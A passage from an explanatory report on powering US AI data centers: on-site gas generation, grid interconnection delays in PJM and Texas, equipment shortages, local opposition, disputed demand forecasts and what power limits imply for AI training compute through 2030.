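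Pennsylvania is also discouraging data center contracts with existing power plants. In August 2026 Governor Josh Shapiro ordered faster state permitting for data centers that bring new power supplies and meet other conditions. Utility Dive reported that analysts at Jefferies thought the order would make it harder for owners of existing plants to sign these contracts in the state, though Amazon's appeared safe.

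### Gas turbines, engines and fuel cells

Most developers who want power quickly burn gas on site. The large combined-cycle plants that utilities prefer, which use the exhaust heat to make more electricity, take about two years to build after a wait of several years for the turbines. Smaller machines are less efficient but arrive sooner. Pandey and colleagues give these figures for late 2025:

| Equipment | Size of one unit | Installed cost per kW | Time needed |
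|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbines (adapted jet engines) | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months for delivery, 2–4 weeks to install |
| Industrial gas turbines | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months for delivery |
| Piston engines | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months for delivery, up to 10 months to install the larger ones |
| Fuel cells | About 0.3 MW | $3,000–4,000 | Weeks to install once delivered |

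Even three years is shorter than the four-to-seven-year wait that Dominion quoted in Loudoun County. In Memphis, xAI avoided waiting for the grid by renting 16 MW turbines, which arrived on trucks, and 34 truck-mounted engines from the energy company VoltaGrid. Tesla batteries smoothed the sudden swings in demand that occur when thousands of chips start or stop at once.

OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, has ten gas turbines with a combined capacity of 360 MW. The plan was to start on gas and add grid power later, an approach called bridge power. Once the grid connection arrives, the turbines can serve as backup, which saves the cost of diesel generators.

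In Ohio, Meta's supplier Williams has assembled 30 turbines and engines of four models to deliver 200 MW. Pandey and colleagues think this suggests that Williams took whichever machines were available in time. A mix of models is harder to maintain, but Meta's campus gets power sooner.

On-site plants also need spare generators. The US grid delivers power about 99.93% of the time, which leaves roughly six hours of outages a year. To match that, a 200 MW site might install 26 engines of 11 MW each, run 23 of them below full output, and keep three in reserve for breakdowns and maintenance. Batteries can cover a short failure, but they typically run out after two to four hours. Large training runs already stop and restart when chips fail, so a campus that only trains AI models can accept more interruptions, which is why the Memphis and Abilene sites could do without much spare generation.

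Air permits can take a year or more, even in Texas, and have already delayed one gigawatt-scale site for OpenAI and Oracle. xAI put a later project on the Tennessee-Mississippi border, and Mississippi approved a power plant when Tennessee was too slow. xAI's turbines in Memphis reportedly lacked pollution controls. According to Ostrovsky, University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, rose sharply in nearby neighborhoods after xAI installed the turbines.

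Fuel cells get permits more easily because they make electricity from gas without burning it. Diesel generators are mostly limited to backup. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that a gigawatt of diesel generators could reach a federal threshold for stricter permitting within a few hours of running.

Much less on-site power is running than the announcements suggest. At the end of 2025, xAI had installed more than 500 MW of turbines near its data centers. Together with Abilene, the two best-known sites had about 0.9 GW. By comparison, twelve suppliers each had US data center orders for more than 400 MW, or at least 4.8 GW in total. According to Pandey and colleagues, every major AI cluster except xAI's still ran mainly on grid power. More on-site capacity has probably started up since then.

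Data centers also lag behind their announcements. In April 2026, OpenAI's Stargate program had 0.3 GW operating in Abilene, compared with more than 9 GW planned across its US sites by 2029, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Some projects may never find a customer. Fermi, a startup planning a huge gas-powered campus in Texas, lost a third of its market value in one day in December 2025 after a prospective tenant ended a $150 million funding deal (Latitude Media's *The great electron race*).

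### Choosing a place with power

Developers can also build where power is easier to get, because distance from users hardly matters for most AI work. Epoch AI estimates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a chatbot takes around ten seconds to write a thousand words. Companies have therefore planned many of their largest campuses in Texas, the Midwest and the South, which have plenty of gas and fewer regulatory obstacles.

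The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) also finds that developers look for ample power, available land and fast permits. It expects data centers to use more than 20% of the electricity in as many as seven more states by 2030, including Indiana, Iowa and Wyoming. EPRI also expects growth in Virginia, the older hub, where data centers' share would rise from more than 25% to 41–59%.

Texas has appealed most to developers. ERCOT's grid carries 90% of the state's electricity and has only a few controlled links to other states. Power sold within it generally doesn't count as interstate commerce, so FERC's orders on large loads don't apply. Texas instead regulates new loads of 75 MW or more under Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025. Developers must pay at least $100,000 for the first study, prove they control the site, and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. New large loads must also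 have equipment that lets the utility cut them off in a grid emergency. Much of this resembles what DOE proposed for the rest of the country.

Data centers have also faced delays connecting to the Texas grid, even though it is outside FERC's reach. In the summer of 2026, Governor Greg Abbott paused new data center connections until ERCOT had audited the projects. Requests had reached 474 GW, more than five times the grid's record peak demand, and many were probably speculative or duplicates. ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December 10, but told state regulators that it would miss the April 2027 date for its first big batch of studies. The delayed projects included 17 large loads, mostly data centers, that needed only final approval to switch on and would eventually draw 6.6 GW.

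Texas may also have too few power plants to meet demand in summer 2028, according to an ERCOT forecast cited in Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in*. Both problems make on-site generation more attractive there, since an off-grid campus doesn't need ERCOT's permission to connect.

Building abroad is more practical for individual campuses than for the whole industry. Epoch AI's range for US AI data center power demand in late 2027 tops out at 30 GW, which would take about 5% of US generation and 2.5% of China's, but 25% of Japan's, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's. Most countries could still host a campus or two. The Persian Gulf states have gas and money, but in April 2026 Epoch AI warned that the war in Iran could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

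### Shortages of equipment and gas

Developers who build on-site plants avoid the wait for a grid connection but have to wait for generating equipment instead. At the end of 2025, the three main makers of large turbines, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, were taking orders for 2028 and 2029. Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* describes the markets for turbines and engines as even tighter than the market for large transformers.

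Turbine manufacturers are expanding cautiously. GE shipped more than 60 GW of turbines in 2001, just before orders collapsed, and now plans to reach only 24 GW a year. Four Western companies make most of the blades, which need rare metals and very precise machining. These blade makers would lose the most if they expanded and AI demand then fell.

High prices are attracting new suppliers. ProEnergy turns engine cores from old Boeing 747s into generators. Boom Supersonic, which is developing a passenger jet, has sold 1.2 GW of turbines to Crusoe, the company building the Abilene campus. But Boom plans to make only 200 MW in 2027 and was still testing the engine in late 2025. This supports Epoch AI's view that spending more increases supply, though too slowly to help a developer who needs power next year.

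The machines also need fuel. *The Rise of AI*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank that favors gas, estimates that powering data centers will take 10–20% more US gas production. New export terminals will need about as much again. The paper describes this growth as technically possible and attributes most of the difficulty to regulation. FERC approves interstate gas pipelines, so a campus that avoids the electric grid may still depend on a FERC decision for its fuel. Pipelines that stay within Texas generally don't need that approval.

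### Local opposition

Residents can block a data center wherever its power comes from. By August 2026, at least 81 cities and counties had moratoria on data centers, according to a National League of Cities database. On November 3, voters in 10 states considered 41 local measures to restrict data centers and sided against the industry in nearly every one, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

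Opponents cite electricity bills, water use and air pollution, Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). On-site gas power may ease the concern about bills, since the campus draws less from the shared grid, but it worsens air pollution. A developer can usually find another town, but moving means starting again on land, permits and gas supply.

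### Power plants that want to use the grid

A developer who builds a power plant still falls under FERC's rules if it wants to connect the plant to the grid. PJM, for example, dropped Oklo's Virginia project from its study cycle, reportedly telling Oklo that the company had never shown the project could keep running through a sudden drop in grid voltage (Howland (2026), *PJM drops Oklo advanced nuclear project from interconnection study cycle*). Oklo said that missing the cycle would set it back at least 18 months (Howland (2026), *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project*), but FERC rejected its complaint.

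The voltage test matters because a power plant that shuts down during a power line fault could leave the grid short of supply. In July 2026 a fault of this kind on one line in northern Virginia caused data centers drawing 3,800 MW to disconnect, the largest such event in PJM's history.

PJM's expedited track for new power plants accepts up to 10 requests a year for two years, and each plant must be at least 250 MW and able to run within three years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*). Twenty plants of the minimum size would add 5 GW. But a gas plant developer can meet the deadline only if it has already ordered turbines.

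An earlier fast track had this problem. Turbine backlogs led Advanced Power Services to ask for changes to a $2 billion gas plant that PJM had already accepted. PJM objected that a waiver would be unfair to other developers (Howland (2026), in *PJM opposes waiver for $2B gas-fired plant in fast-track interconnection review*), and FERC sided with PJM in July (Howland (2026), in *FERC denies waiver for $2B gas-fired plant in PJM’s fast-track review*).

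A plant that supplies only its own campus can avoid these reviews by staying off the grid permanently. It then has no outside backup and no way to sell surplus power, so the owner has to pay for every backup machine. VoltaGrid and other suppliers recommend this arrangement and offer to run the whole system for a fee. But xAI and Crusoe, which both started on gas, sought grid connections.

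## The case that demand forecasts are too high, and what power implies for AI scaling

The wait for a grid connection and the price of a gas turbine both depend on how many data centers companies actually build. Nobody knows that number, and forecasts for the next few years differ by tens of gigawatts.

### Counting the servers

The best-known US estimate, LBNL's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi et al., December 2024), is based on equipment rather than developers' plans. It combines data on server shipments with estimates of how long each type of server stays in use, multiplies the number in service by the power each one draws, and adds storage, networking and cooling. The total for 2023 was 176 TWh, or 4.4% of US electricity, up from 58 TWh in 2014. Servers with AI chips used more than 40 TWh of that, up from less than 2 TWh in 2017.

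LBNL projected that U.S. data centers would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028. The range is wide because nobody knew how many AI chips companies would buy by then, how heavily they would use them, or how efficiently they would cool them.

Grid planners need forecasts in gigawatts, and 325–580 TWh over a year is an average draw of 37–66 GW. Data centers rarely use all their connected capacity. LBNL assumed that they use 50% on average, which implies 74–132 GW of capacity. At the 70% that PJM assumes, the same servers would need only 53–95 GW, so this one assumption changes the top of the range by almost 40 GW.

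Newer estimates mostly fall in the lower half of LBNL's range, which was for 2028. In April 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that US data centers would use about 426 TWh in 2030. Stover and Patria (2026), consultants at Charles River Associates whom PJM hired to check its numbers, projected that US data center demand would grow 17% a year until 2032, before accounting for limits on supply. LBNL's range implied growth of 13–27% a year. Utilities' forecasts are higher. In November 2025 the consultancy Grid Strategies found that they added up to about 90 GW of data center growth by 2030, compared with about 65 GW in market analysts' estimates.

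### PJM's forecasts

PJM publishes a new 20-year load forecast around the start of each year and uses it to plan transmission lines and decide how much capacity to buy.

| Forecast | Growth in summer peak over ten years | Peak at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.7% a year | 179 GW in 2034 |
| 2025 | 3.1% a year | 210 GW in 2035 |
| 2026 | 3.6% a year | 222 GW in 2036 |

Data centers account for all of the projected growth in PJM's peak demand between 2026 and 2031. According to Modo Energy, large loads add 35.1 GW while the total grows by 34.6 GW, so the contribution from everything else falls by 0.5 GW.

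The 2026 forecast raised the long-term figures but lowered the near-term ones. PJM (2026) cut its estimate for summer 2028 by 4.4 GW, or 2.6%, partly because a project now counts in the near-term years only if the customer has signed a contract or made a construction commitment. PJM discounts later projects for uncertainty. PJM (2026) also assumes that a data center takes at least 36 months to reach full demand and then uses 70% of its final capacity, unless the utility can justify another figure. By default, a 500 MW data center that opens in 2027 therefore adds 350 MW to the forecast, reaching that level in 2030 at the earliest.

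The forecast also shows more of the growth happening outside northern Virginia. Dominion's zone had 68% of the data center load that utilities reported to PJM for July 2025. Its share of the forecast falls to 36% by 2030, as data center load grows faster in Ohio, Pennsylvania and the Chicago area.

### Reasons to doubt the numbers

PJM has no queue for large loads and relies on utilities to report expected demand, so developers' duplicate requests can end up in its forecast. RTO Insider quoted a former senior director at Google who thought there could be five to ten times as many requests as data centers. PJM nevertheless reduced the utilities' numbers only minimally in its 2025 forecast.

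Some sites are also speculative. A site with a place in line for power can sell for much more than one without, even if no one has agreed to use it. Maryland's consumer advocate, the Office of People's Counsel, described a data center "land rush" in *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast* (2025), a letter to PJM's board, and complained that utilities applied different standards to the requests they forwarded.

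Chip supply limits data center growth, however many duplicate requests inflate the forecasts. London Economics, in a 2025 study for an environmental group, calculated that meeting US forecasts for 2030 would take about 90% of the world's new chip supply, although the country buys less than half. PJM's own forecast is for 35 GW of growth in five years. Stover and Patria put PJM's share of the North American market at 35%, which implies growth of about 100 GW across the continent, or 20 GW a year. At roughly 2 kW per AI chip, including servers and cooling, that is 10 million chips a year. In October 2025 Nvidia reported orders for about 10 million chips through the end of 2026, but those orders covered two years and the whole world. Other companies also make AI chips, and production is growing quickly, so the forecast is possible, but it leaves little room for setbacks.

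PJM seems to share some of these doubts. Before the 2026 forecast, its chief operating officer, Stu Bresler, warned that the figure for mid-2027 would be "appreciably lower", and PJM wanted more evidence of how fast developers could build with chips and electronics in short supply (E&E News' *PJM to ratchet down projected AI power demand for eastern US*). For the 2027 forecast, due in January, utilities had to ask large customers whether they had filed duplicate requests elsewhere, though developers have little reason to disclose them (PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests*, 2026).

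### Reasons to believe them

Forecasts have also been too low. In 2021 PJM expected its summer peak to grow by just 0.3% a year (Behr 2026, *PJM trims projections of AI-driven electricity demand*), so anyone who relied on that forecast to plan power plants would have built almost none.

The one direct check available also favors the forecasters. In May, PJM (2026) compared its 2025 forecast with what data centers drew in July 2025. In the four zones with data for both, demand peaked at 8,167 MW, about 8% above the forecast of 7,566 MW. The comparison is imperfect because the older forecasts may include more than data centers (Boyd, 2026, *Data Center Accuracy Report*). It also tests a forecast made six months ahead, when nearly all of the buildings already existed, whereas the sceptics dispute forecasts for 2028 and later.

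Chip orders are better evidence of future electricity demand than requests for power, because a company that has paid for chips will run them somewhere. Nvidia valued its orders at $500 billion. But chip orders cover only the next year or two and don't specify a location, so they support a national forecast for 2027 much better than a regional one for 2031.

The consultants' method could also underestimate demand. Stover and Patria cap demand at the tightest of three limits (power, chips and materials). If customers want 100 GW and the industry can supply only 80 GW, the next year's growth starts from 80 GW, and the unmet 20 GW is not added to demand in later years. They also assume that growth in the size of AI training runs will slow sharply by 2030 as developers run out of public data. That slowdown may not happen, because companies already train models on text generated by other models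 and on problems with checkable answers.

### Who pays for a wrong forecast

PJM's capacity auctions set costs based on demand forecasts years before anyone can check them. PJM's market monitor attributed to data centers $6.3 billion of the costs in the 2028/29 auction and nearly half of the $63.6 billion in the last four auctions (Howland (2026), *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Much of this cost was for data centers that had not been built. The monitor found that in the previous auction, forecasts of future data centers raised prices by 61%, while existing and committed ones added 4% (Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026)).

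That earlier auction, held in December 2025 for 2027/28, left PJM about 6.5 GW short of its target. A month later PJM lowered its summer 2027 demand forecast by about 4 GW, which reduced the shortfall to about 2.6 GW, Utility Dive reported. Customers still had to pay the auction price.

To avoid a repeat, consumer advocates and the monitor urged PJM in November to delay its next auction, planned for December 2026, until it had removed data centers from the forecast (Howland 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

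If the forecasts are too low, the risk is outages. A study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator modeled PJM in 2030 with continued data center growth. In the worst case, it found shortages on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times PJM's planning standard (DiGangi (2026), in *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*).

### The emergency purchase

PJM's attempt to buy emergency capacity is the best test so far. Its auction for 2028/29 left it 6,831 MW short. On July 31, 2026, PJM asked FERC to approve a one-time purchase to fill the gap, arguing that data center demand could grow by 70 GW by 2038 (Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). It planned to start taking offers on September 30.

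On September 29, FERC accepted most of the plan but suspended it for five months, mainly over how PJM would divide the costs (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, 2026). PJM filed an amended version on October 29. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), PJM would take offers from March 1 to March 28, 2027, set the final amount on April 28 and announce the results on May 10. Contracts could last up to 15 years, at an average price of no more than $555 per megawatt per day. PJM would divide the cost among zones by how much their large loads are expected to grow between summer 2026 and 2028/29.

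By then, much of the need may have disappeared. *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reported that utilities had lowered their forecasts for large loads, and that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated PJM might have to buy as little as 630 MW.

| Amount bought | Cost per year at the price ceiling | Cost over 15 years |
|---|---|---|
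| 6,831 MW | $1.4 billion | $21 billion |
| 630 MW | $0.13 billion | $1.9 billion |

If FERC had let the purchase go ahead in the autumn, PJM could have signed 15-year contracts for about ten times the capacity it turned out to need. This strongly supports the sceptics, because the lower numbers came from the utilities themselves.

It doesn't show that the AI boom is fading, though. The reduction is less than 4% of the peak that PJM expects in 2028. A capacity shortfall is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest change in the forecast can nearly erase it. Jefferies read the cuts in January's forecast as delays, not weak demand, and the same may be true of these. Utilities may also have become too cautious, since a zone that reports more growth pays more under the new plan. The 630 MW figure is the analysts' estimate, which PJM will replace with its own in April.

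Better records would help distinguish delayed projects from cancelled ones. In October DOE made what Utility Dive described as a rare filing at FERC, asking PJM to track whether each project enters service or is delayed, reduced or cancelled (Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). DOE wanted the tracking to help PJM charge the cost of new power plants to the customers who made them necessary. The same data would also show, for the first time, what fraction of requested megawatts turns into running data centers. The registry that FERC approved for PJM the same month could be a first step toward collecting it.

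### From power to training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in FLOP. It is the product of four things:

training compute = power × operations per joule × length of the run × utilization

A joule is the energy used by one watt of power in one second. Utilization here means the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves, often around 40%.

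The table assumes a site with 1 GW for everything, including cooling. It compares Nvidia's Blackwell chips, widely installed in 2025 and 2026, with the figures Stover and Patria start from, which match Nvidia's H100 of 2022. Each Blackwell chip uses about 2 kW once the rest of the server and the cooling are included. Stover and Patria start from 700 W per chip, add 84% for the rest of the server, and then add 10% on top for cooling and other overheads.

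| | H100 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Power per chip, all included | 1.4 kW | 2.0 kW |
| Chips on a 1 GW site | 706,000 | 500,000 |
| Top speed of one chip, operations per second | 0.99 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Training compute in 100 days at 40% utilization | 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The Blackwell figure is about 200 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in 2023. Newer chips provided 1.8 times as much training per gigawatt.

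Stover and Patria put recent growth in training compute at 4.3 times a year. In their figures, chips get 1.34 times faster each year and draw 1.1 times as much power, so operations per joule grow by about 1.22 times. Power for the largest training runs has roughly doubled every year, which combined with the efficiency gain accounts for growth of 2.4 times a year. The remaining factor of nearly 1.8 has to come from longer runs, better utilization and techniques such as less precise arithmetic. Those gains can't continue for long, because utilization can't pass 100% and a run that takes a year risks being out of date before it ends. Without them, training compute would grow only 2.4 times a year even if power kept doubling.

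Now suppose power grows half as fast, doubling every two years, while everything else stays on trend.

| After three years | Power doubles every year | Power doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| Training compute | 80 times | 28 times |

After three years, compute is at about 35% of the trend level, and it reaches that level about 11 months late. The delay is smaller than "half as fast" suggests because power is only one of the four factors.

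### What power allows by 2030

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla et al., Epoch AI, August 2024) projects single campuses of 1–5 GW, enough for training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A network of US sites might have 2–45 GW, enough for 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The paper concludes that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will probably be feasible by the end of the decade, and that power is the tightest limit, ahead of chips and data.

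A training run with 5,000 times the compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would need about 6 GW. Epoch AI got this estimate by multiplying the 27 MW that Meta used to train Llama by 5,000, then dividing by 24. It assumed that chips would become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic would double their speed, and runs would last three times as long.

Two years later, developers are planning campuses that exceed that range, but what they have built is still below it. OpenAI's planned 10 GW campus in Ohio is twice Epoch AI's upper figure for a single site, though most of it will probably come after 2030. OpenAI's Abilene campus had only 0.3 GW running in April 2026. In a 2025 report with EPRI, Epoch AI raised its estimate and projected that the largest training run of 2030 would draw 4–16 GW.

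The 1 GW example fits the bottom of the 2024 range. With four more years of improvement in operations per joule, the same site could do about 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP takes a much bigger campus or several working together, and construction has to start by about 2027.

### Why capability may slow less than power

Developers also find ways to train an equally good model with less compute. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, one year of better algorithms would make up for the whole shortfall in the example above. But researchers find these improvements by running experiments, which also need power, so a power shortage could slow them.

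Companies can also split training across several sites. Each site works on a different part of the data, and the sites regularly exchange updates so that they all end up with the same model. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centers in 2023, and Microsoft has since linked AI campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta for the same purpose. Three sites with 300 MW each are much easier to find than one with 900 MW, so a long wait for power in one place, such as Loudoun County, matters less for training.

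Finally, a company can move power between uses. Stover and Patria assume that the final training run takes only 10% of research and development compute, so a company short of power could triple that share and still have most of this compute left for experiments. It could also take capacity from the systems that serve users, but would lose revenue. Either move works only once or twice, so it can cover a delay of a year or so but not a permanent slowdown.

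Serving users has no such cushion. Stover and Patria project that the power used for it will grow by 75% a year until 2032, from a small base, compared with 10% for training. If that is roughly right, a company that can't get enough power would probably still train its next model, then have to ration access or charge more.
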